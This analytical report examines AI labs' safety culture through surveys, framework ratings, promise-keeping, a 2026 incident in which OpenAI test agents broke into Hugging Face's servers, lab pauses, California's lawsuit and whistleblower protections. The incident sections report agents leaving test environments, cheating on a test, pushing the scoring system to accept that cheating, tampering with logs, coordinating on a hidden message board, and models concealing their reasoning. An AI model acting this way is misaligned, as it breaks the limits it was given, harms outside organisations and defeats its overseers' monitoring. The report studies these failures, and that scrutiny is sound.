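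Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep for internal use any models that could greatly speed up AI research, and a fifth expected labs to release them. The most common reason for keeping a model internal, raised in 12 interviews, was that releasing it would help competitors. Participants in six interviews raised worries about security, or about others copying or misusing the model. If labs do keep these models internal, an outside assessor who examines only released models will miss the most capable ones. Almost all of the 25 participants favoured measures to make labs more transparent.

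Field and colleagues collected individuals' forecasts, not observations of how a company reached a decision. They invited 182 people, about 86% of whom did not take part, and found ten of the 25 participants through recommendations and professional contacts. They also used Claude, a model made by Anthropic, to sort some of the answers into categories, although the interviewees included Anthropic researchers.

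Studies of this kind may be scarce partly because of how AI safety researchers usually work. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025. Almost 94% relied on automated measurements, such as a model's score on a test, while about 1% studied people and 0.4%, or roughly nine papers, audited a system. Researchers can often test a model remotely, but they need a company's permission to sit in on its launch meetings. Nearly all of these papers appeared at conferences on machine learning and language processing, so the count probably excludes studies published in management journals.

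### What experts think labs should do

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, surveyed lab staff, academics, and people at think tanks and nonprofits for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). It invited 92 experts in April and May 2023, and 51 (55%) responded. Respondents rated how far they agreed that labs should adopt each of 50 safety practices, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

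The experts supported almost every practice. Ninety-eight percent agreed that labs should have third parties audit their models, and the same share supported risk assessments before release and tests for dangerous capabilities. The practices with the lowest average scores were notifying other labs (0.4), avoiding sudden jumps in capability (0.6) and letting labs scrutinise one another (0.7).

Lab staff gave higher ratings on average (1.54) than people in civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16). The differences were statistically significant, but the test overstates their certainty because it treated 2,285 ratings from only 51 people as separate pieces of evidence. Someone who likes safety rules will probably rate many of the 50 practices highly. The air traffic studies had a similar problem, with thousands of questionnaires but only 21 countries. Schuett and colleagues found no significant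 differences when they compared the groups on each practice separately.

A more serious limitation is that GovAI asked what labs should do, and respondents could agree without committing to anything. Nearly all staff in the American nuclear survey likewise agreed that they were responsible for raising concerns. A lab employee may sincerely support outside audits while working for a company that refuses them. GovAI also chose respondents for their expertise in AI safety and governance, so their answers may not represent the views of a typical engineer.

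### Grading the frameworks

Researchers without access to a company can still check whether its managers have promised such practices in writing. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, did this for 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

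A framework could score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with 0% for no mention. Firm promises scored higher than statements that a company "may consider" doing something. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, which is the average of its 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% in these groups. The Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

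The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the 12 companies on each criterion. It would score 54% overall and 75% for governance, where the median was 20%. Risk committees and internal auditors have existed in other industries for decades, so the immaturity of AI science is a poor excuse for the low governance scores.

The scores for outside audit show that, by 2025, these documents contained little of what the experts had agreed on. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for promising yearly outside audits, but SaferAI had helped write its framework. Anthropic scored 75%, but the outside reviews it promised cover whether it follows its procedures, not whether they work. OpenAI scored 50%, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored 10% each. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators report independently and without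 suppression.

Scoring like this involves judgement, and SaferAI's standard is deliberately demanding. But the researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them against the text.

### How to score 75% on risk culture

One of the 65 criteria was whether a company has a "strong risk culture". The chip maker NVIDIA scored 16% overall but 75% on this criterion, the highest of the 12 companies. Its framework describes "embedding risk-aware practices into the daily work of engineers, researchers and product managers". It also mentions regular safety drills and interviews with engineering teams about early warning signs.

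These are sensible practices, but NVIDIA earned the score for describing them. To award it, Stelling and colleagues did not have to find an engineer who had taken part in a drill or learn what happened after someone reported a warning sign. In Schein's terms, the framework is an artifact and the quoted passage states a value. An auditor could check fairly quickly whether NVIDIA follows the practices by asking for the dates of the last three drills, the attendees' names, and a list of what changed afterwards.

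xAI's score is harder to defend. It got 50% partly because its framework raised the possibility of surveying employees about important future developments in AI. Even if xAI ran this survey, the answers would reveal what its staff expect from AI and very little about how they treat risk.

Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on this criterion, but a low score does not show that a company has a bad culture. Managers at a careful company may see no reason to describe its culture in a framework. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may be too low for companies that do more than they publish and too high for those that do less. They add that outsiders cannot tell these two kinds of company apart without independent audits.

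### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, uses a wider range of evidence. Its latest *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected company documents, news reports, test results and answers to its own questionnaire up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew about, and the institute averaged their grades.

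The table compares the five main labs' results in the Index with their scores from Stelling and colleagues.

| Lab | Framework score | Framework score for governance | Index grade | Index grade for governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C | C− |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | F | F |

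Of the other four companies, the Chinese firms Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, while China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed.

Both studies rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second on governance, but they put the other three labs in opposite orders. One study scored xAI's framework slightly higher than Google DeepMind's and Meta's, partly because it promises to protect whistleblowers, while the Index's reviewers gave xAI a failing grade. The two studies define governance differently and the Index is more recent, so both could be right. But a lab's rank depends a good deal on which evidence the raters count.

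Small changes in the Index deserve little attention. OpenAI fell from C+ to C in this edition, but its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 short of a C+. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

The institute sent its 35-question survey to the companies, not to a sample of their staff. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had answered the previous edition. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five of eight companies answered that edition. Sixteen of the 35 questions in the latest survey are about whistleblowing policies, and six are about outside testing before release. A company's policy department could probably answer many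 of them without talking to anyone who trains or tests models.

One of the 37 indicators is whether the company answered the survey. Another is whether it has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. The Index therefore partly measures cooperation with the institute and agreement with a particular policy.

Mistral, which releases models that anyone can download and modify, told the news agency AFP that the Index did not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection is partly fair, because one indicator measures whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and preventing this is very hard once people have their own copies. But this does not explain why Mistral had no published safety framework,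 and Z.ai got a better grade even though it also releases open models.

The Index's closest measure of safety culture is an indicator of whether employees feel they can safely report concerns. It is based on leaders' behaviour, past incidents and third-party reports, not on a survey of employees. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its approach "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture", and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

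### Have companies kept their promises?

A few researchers have compared what AI companies promise with what they do, which is closer to Schein's search for conflicts between values and practice. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting the files that contain their models. But the researchers could count only what companies had disclosed, and sensible security teams keep some of their defences secret, so a company that scored zero may still have had protections.

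The results are clearer when outsiders can check a promise without the company's help. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that 12 had done so and named six that had not, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). In the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai to publish one. Stelling and colleagues also note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, which is similar to a system card, despite a commitment to share its evaluation results.

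Companies can also change a promise before anyone checks whether they kept it. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. Barkett and colleagues proposed this kind of comparison as part of a test for whether a company is learning or lowering its standards. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and removed a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". It also added a provision that lets it justify a release by comparing the extra risk with the risk from competitors' models.

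Neither company clearly explained these changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies had learned something or lowered their standards. Google DeepMind does at least say openly in its new provision that its standards depend on what its rivals do. Anthropic, by contrast, published extensive reasons when it removed its promise to pause development unilaterally, so critics can dispute them.

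A lab can also improve its compliance score by promising less, if researchers publish only the share of promises kept. A lab that promises ten tests before each launch and runs eight would score 80%, while a lab that promises three and runs all three would score 100% despite doing less testing.

### How much of the culture has anyone observed?

The interviews with ethics staff are the best evidence about culture because they describe what managers reward and what happens to people who raise problems. But most took place at other kinds of technology company or in an earlier period. At today's labs, Field and colleagues recorded what researchers expect to happen, and GovAI recorded what experts think should happen. The ratings cover artifacts and stated values and, where a promise is easy to check, a little of what companies do. None of these studies followed a lab through a launch to see whether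 it put test results ahead of the schedule.

Researchers have done similar work elsewhere, such as watching nurses at work for the European hospital study. At an AI lab, a researcher might spend several months with the team that runs the evaluations. She could record the planned launch date before the results came in, watch what happened if the results were bad, and interview both the product managers and the testers.

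A lab would have good reasons to hesitate before admitting a researcher, since she would see unreleased models and might publish something embarrassing. Her presence might also change how staff behave, because people tend to be more careful when someone is watching. The labs most willing to admit her would probably be those whose managers already thought they had little to hide.

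## What did the labs do when caution was costly?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Over the next four months, OpenAI, outside investigators, journalists and the state of California each gave an account of what OpenAI had known and done. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models, and several labs paused work or held back a model. These events show more about how labs behave under pressure than any framework does, although much of the record comes from people with something to defend or prove.

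The labs can be compared on who could have stopped the work, what warning the lab had, what it gave up, and what it changed afterwards. Far more is public about OpenAI than about its rivals, partly because it published a detailed report on its own failures. Some of its rivals may look better only because less is known about them.

### OpenAI's safety teams

In 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. The company dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders left. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that OpenAI then disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader resigned, and a third team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026, after 16 months.

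In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain became the third person to hold that job since 2024. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the change would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

The latest change is disputed. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. Both accounts agree that separate senior people are responsible for biological and cyber risks, but OpenAI adds that all of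 them report to Jain and considers that a team.

Reorganising a safety team is weak evidence of carelessness. A central team can end up merely filing the warnings colleagues send it, and safety staff who work beside the engineers may spot problems sooner. Critics reply that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product. Barkett and colleagues wanted labs to separate the power to halt a release from the power to approve one, which is harder when one executive oversees both research and safety.

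Repeated reorganisation may do more harm than any single change. Schein expected companies that keep losing their leaders to have weak cultures, and Ali and colleagues found that reshuffles broke up the relationships ethics workers relied on. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reported that OpenAI's heads of safety and ethics and its chief futurist left as the company prepared to go public. An unnamed source described the wider executive departures as an overdue clear-out of poor performers, a claim outsiders can't check.

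### The warnings before the attack

The attack began in tests of how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit software weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards, and a research model that the company used only internally was mainly responsible. Testers often remove safeguards to measure what a model can do at its most dangerous, which makes it more important to isolate the test environment.

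OpenAI had at least two warnings before the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* recounts that in late May an internal team noticed models reaching the open internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board. The on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

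Hugging Face's investigators later recovered about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The first came 12 days after the June alert. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. The damage to customers seems to have been small. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the tests.

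Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without naming OpenAI, and OpenAI disclosed its role five days later. Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. Simon Willison, a software developer, built a timeline from the company's conference talk. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), he wrote that after an internal investigation OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have some credentials revoked and learned that they had already been revoked. California alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In either case, OpenAI's monitoring did not lead it to stop the attack while it was happening.

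OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Hindsight makes the June decision look worse. The agents were supposed to behave like hackers, so the on-call staff may have found it hard to tell a dangerous action from a successful test. It would help to know how many alerts the tool raised in a normal week, since ignoring one alert out of 500 is a different mistake from ignoring one out of three.

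The May warning is harder to excuse, because the test environment was specifically meant to prevent access to the internet. The sequence resembles the normalisation of deviance, but nobody has published what the on-call staff were thinking or whether they knew about the May warning. If they didn't, structural secrecy would be the better explanation. Staff who knew about the message board also seem not to have told the executives responsible for security, and it is unclear why.

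The on-call staff considered stopping the evaluation and chose not to, so a lack of authority was apparently not the problem. With a rule fixed in advance, such as "any unauthorised contact with the internet ends the test", they would not have had to decide.

### What the investigators examined

OpenAI investigated itself with help from outside security advisers. It also let in three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI, for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what the agents did. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), the agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and also tried to tamper with logs. About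 1,200 agents used the message board.

That is valuable evidence about the agents, but the investigation's stated purpose was to understand the models' behaviour, not to explain why people let the evaluation continue. The public depends mostly on OpenAI for that explanation, much as INSAG depended on the Soviet account of Chernobyl.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* sets out a plan covering security and containment, monitoring, alignment (making models pursue the goals people intend) and incident response. Incident response matters a great deal because better monitoring would help only if someone acts on the alerts. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) found serious gaps in monitoring and governance. The security advisers IANS consulted thought OpenAI's report left open what standards and controls the industry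 should adopt.

OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. Correcting this technical fault depends partly on the organisation, because someone has to notice what the training rewards and have time to fix it before the next run.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some work after the attack. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It also paused, for two weeks, some of the training that prepares models for release, and held back its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August, as it later explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

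On 1 September OpenAI classed Astra as critical, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations. The version it planned for the public refuses requests for help with advanced hacking. The classification therefore led to restrictions and a short delay, but the launch went ahead.

California alleges that another escape followed on 20 September, when an agent got out of its test environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, according to the complaint, but the run continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in. If that is right, the company responded much faster than in June, when staff saw an alert and let the evaluation run, but it still lacked an automatic stop two months after the worst incident in its history.

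By 25 September OpenAI had announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to the escape on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, which leaves the company to judge its own readiness.

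OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is the clearest case of a lab giving up a planned product because of a test result.

Outsiders can't tell how far these pauses set the labs back. A lab that pauses training loses time against its rivals, and how much it loses depends on what they do meanwhile. It can still sell the models it already has, so OpenAI's revenue at the time of the August pause, more than $40 billion a year or over $1.5 billion a fortnight, is not a measure of what the company lost.

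### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and of creating a public nuisance, which in California law means a harm to a whole community. Bonta makes the allegations "based on information and belief", meaning that he believes them but has not yet proved them, and no court has ruled on them.

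Bonta calls the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. His evidence is largely the company's conduct. He says OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses, ignored or missed signs of escape, and broke its own internal policies. Conduct is a sensible way to study culture, and close to what Schein recommended, but missed warnings can also come from incompetence, overwork or a badly designed alarm. To show that the company put growth first, the state would need something like a message in which a manager refused to stop a test because of a deadline.

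The claim about internal policies may be the easiest to settle. If a written policy required staff to end an evaluation after an escape and they continued it, that would clearly be a breach, regardless of motive.

The most quoted figure in the case comes from Bonta's allegation that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 of these incidents, about a third, by the time of the lawsuit. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the company reported the 80 cases itself, and that they were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, and labs have no agreed way to count such events.

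Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says it answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI did apparently give his office the figure of 80, which was not in its interest. But an investigator can't tell from the total alone which escapes were trivial and which were serious.

OpenAI's fullest reply appears in Smalley (2026), *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. A spokesperson listed the technical report, the independent report, stronger safeguards and notices to affected organisations, and said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general. The spokesperson also complained that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified. Other labs' incidents support that last point, but it doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI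 ignored its own warnings.

The fines would probably matter less than the court order California is seeking, which would change how OpenAI tests its models. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for the two named defendants, the fines would total $400,000, which OpenAI earned in about five minutes at its August rate. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The state also wants the defendants to surrender any profits from unlawful conduct.

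Bonta's office cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), from the newsletter Shopifreaks, which cites Politico. He may therefore have his own interest in showing that he enforces the agreement. It is unclear whether the committee considered the research model before staff tested it with reduced safeguards.

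### Anthropic

Anthropic rewrote its safety framework in February 2026 and dropped its earlier promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

The change makes sense in the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, because a less careful lab may overtake one that stops alone. But if every lab adopted the same rule, none would pause in a close race, which is when the model predicts the most danger. Anthropic would also itself judge whether its lead was significant.

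The old promise might have failed anyway when tested. A lab that says it will not stop alone at least gives governments accurate information about what they would have to regulate.

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. The incidents went back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so Anthropic's own containment had failed months before it told the public. How this reflects on its safety culture depends on when staff first noticed. The disclosure was quick if they found the breaches in late July while checking for problems like OpenAI's, but slow if someone had known since spring.

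Anthropic halted cyber evaluations by outsiders and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These steps were narrower than the general pause it had once promised, but they show that a lab can stop particular activities even without a large lead over its competitors. This may be because stopping one kind of training for a few weeks sets a lab back much less than stopping development.

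### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

There is little evidence about the other three labs. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He mentioned the delay while implying that the industry did not need to slow down. Because the example suited his argument that companies can be trusted to hold back on their own, it would be more convincing with the test results and the original launch date.

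Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model at the end of September and initially restricted access to it. A lab might limit access to watch for misuse or because it is short of computing power, and the restriction alone doesn't show which.

For Google DeepMind and xAI, the better evidence is still what they wrote or failed to write, such as the missing model card for Grok 4. Google DeepMind's provision for weighing a release against the risks of competitors' models and Anthropic's new policy both make a lab's caution depend on its rivals.

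Tests run by outsiders went wrong too. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two cases. In one, Irregular, a contractor that tests models for several labs, accidentally left a test environment connected to the internet, and an OpenAI model attacked a real website that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. Irregular told OpenAI about related incidents involving other labs, which OpenAI did not name.

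The other case involved Britain's AI Security Institute, which found 19 events in which models went beyond the limits of a test. Two involved an OpenAI model and 17 involved another lab's models. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access but had not told them clearly how they could use it. It took about three days to notice the problem, then contained it within roughly an hour. OpenAI's staff had let their evaluation keep running after the June alert. The time between a warning and a stop is useful to compare, and labs could report it without revealing much about their models.

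METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It also told Congress that many labs rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). Weak containment therefore looks like an industry-wide problem, but this does not show that every lab would have responded to the same warnings in the same way.

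### Caution or a reaction to exposure?

Each pause can be read generously, as a lab that found a danger and made a sacrifice to deal with it, or cynically, as a lab that was already in trouble and wanted to look responsible. The table lists what happened before each pause.

| Lab | What it paused or held back in 2026 | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training, in August | The Hugging Face attack, already public |
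| Anthropic | Outside cyber tests and riskier training | Its own disclosure of three break-ins |
| OpenAI | Wider work on its most capable models, in September | New escapes and reports about government websites |
| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests |
| Meta | The launch of Muse | Safety and security concerns, by its own account |

OpenAI's behaviour before and after July seems to favour the cynical reading. In June, when nobody outside the company knew about the problem, staff saw an alert and carried on. By August, the attack was public and 15 state attorneys general had ordered the company to preserve its records (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026), and the company then stopped.

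But the attack also gave the lab new evidence of danger, on top of the bad publicity. In June the staff had seen agents misbehave inside a test, and by August they knew that such agents could break into another company. Even a lab that didn't care about its reputation would have had a better reason to pause than it had in June. The timing alone therefore can't show how much the lab was influenced by embarrassment and how much by the new evidence.

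GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of caution because OpenAI reportedly acted on an internal test result, before the model had harmed any customer. Sceptics could answer that OpenAI had strong reason to avoid another incident because it was already under investigation. That was the case, but it may not matter much to the people the model would have put at risk. If scrutiny makes a lab act on its test results, it is serving its purpose. It is less clear whether OpenAI would keep acting on them once the scrutiny eased.

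The public record also overrepresents pauses that follow a scandal. If a lab's staff stop a test at the first sign of trouble, fix the fault and restart it the next day, journalists may never hear of it. The most careful lab might therefore have the fewest publicly known pauses, but so might a careless lab that has been lucky.

To tell them apart, outsiders would need dated internal records showing who saw the June alert and whom they told, what launch date a lab had planned before its tests came back, and whether anyone argued against a pause. The California case might make some of these public, because each side in an American civil lawsuit can demand documents from the other. If the parties settle early, the records may stay private.

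## Can employees raise concerns inside the company and with outsiders?

Staff often know what a lab's internal records would show long before a court can order the lab to release them. An auditor can ask for documents but may not know which ones matter, and a board usually sees what managers choose to show it. An employee who ran the tests can quickly tell the auditor or the board that one was skipped.

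Suppose a tester at an AI lab discovers that the monitoring software was off for half of a dangerous evaluation. She could tell her manager, the lab's safety committee, the board, an outside assessor, a regulator or a journalist. Those later in this list are less likely to share responsibility for the problem, but telling them is more likely to break a promise of confidentiality.

### From the manager to the press

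If an employee finds that monitoring has been switched off, her manager could switch it back on that afternoon and already has the right to know everything she knows. But the manager may also be responsible for the launch date. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty US House Democrats sent to OpenAI on 29 October 2026. According to the letter, two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly in testing, and the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

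California would need evidence of this kind to show that OpenAI put growth first. So far the evidence is third-hand, because the lawmakers relied on a New York Times report. If the report is accurate, the employees could speak freely and got an answer, much like the engineers at Thiokol, but the executives put the schedule first.

A safety committee or a board can overrule the manager if staff can reach its members. In early 2024, investigators examined the conduct of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whom the board had briefly removed the previous November. They gave employees no confidential way to send them information, according to a Washington Post report cited in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Anonymous channels also help less in a small team, because if only four people ran the evaluation, the manager can more easily guess who raised the concern.

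An outside assessor would probably understand an employee's safety concern and has no launch date to meet. But under the scheme OpenAI announced in November 2026, one assessor, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Such an employee could not have that conversation without OpenAI finding out.

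Regulators can demand documents, and the law protects some employees who report concerns to them, but regulators also need specific information. The California Attorney General's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control. That is an opinion about the technology, and an investigator would learn more from someone who knew which alerts the staff had ignored.

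A journalist can inform the public within days. In November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release. *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, in IBTimes UK, summarises the report, including claims that some models had hidden how they reached their answers. Anonymity protects such sources, but readers cannot tell what each one saw, and the companies can answer in equally general terms. OpenAI told Axios it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

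Pay in shares increases the financial risk of using any of these routes. Lab staff often receive part of their pay in shares that they earn over several years, and they forfeit the unearned shares if they leave early. If an employee has $2 million of shares still to come and thinks a complaint carries a 5% risk of dismissal, her expected loss is $100,000, before any effect on her salary or her next job.

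### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. The terms also forbade them to mention the promise, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and the company released former employees from the terms. Transformer reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left in April, said he had given up his equity to stay free to criticise the company. Agreements like these can make a lab look better than it is, because outsiders may assume that former staff who stay silent have no complaints.

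Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, resigned that same month. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "struggling for compute", despite OpenAI's earlier promise. An auditor could check the claim about compute against records of computer use. The claim about safety culture is a judgement, but it came from a senior manager who had been arguing with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time.

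In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of AI labs, most of them from OpenAI, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter that VentureBeat printed in full. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws focus on illegal acts, while many of their concerns were about risks not yet regulated. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms and to create an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to let staff criticise them openly, as long as the staff protected trade secrets.

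Their fourth request, which was harder for a company to accept, was that staff be able to publish confidential information about risks without retaliation if other routes had failed. Someone would have to decide when those routes had failed, and an employee who was wrong about a danger could reveal a secret to rivals without improving safety. The signatories accepted that staff should first use a proper anonymous process if one existed, so a company could greatly reduce the risk of leaks by setting one up.

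### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, in The Free Press Journal, dates the firings to 1 October 2026. The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this text to see how a model makes its decisions. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper that urged developers to preserve this ability. Wang was a co-author. By the summer of 2026, staff at some labs were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing less of their reasoning down. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, proposed that companies avoid such designs,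 and by August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that he had OpenAI's permission to talk to Greenblatt about it and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

Greenblatt was also helping METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for that work. The two messaged each other on OpenAI's internal system and on Signal, an encrypted app. Korbak had argued inside the company that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, who ran research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from OpenAI's intellectual property.

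On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI called them to simultaneous meetings and fired them. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies being the source, and all three researchers deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company.

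The table shows what the researchers say OpenAI told them, and how they reply.

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked to lose the access, opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once |

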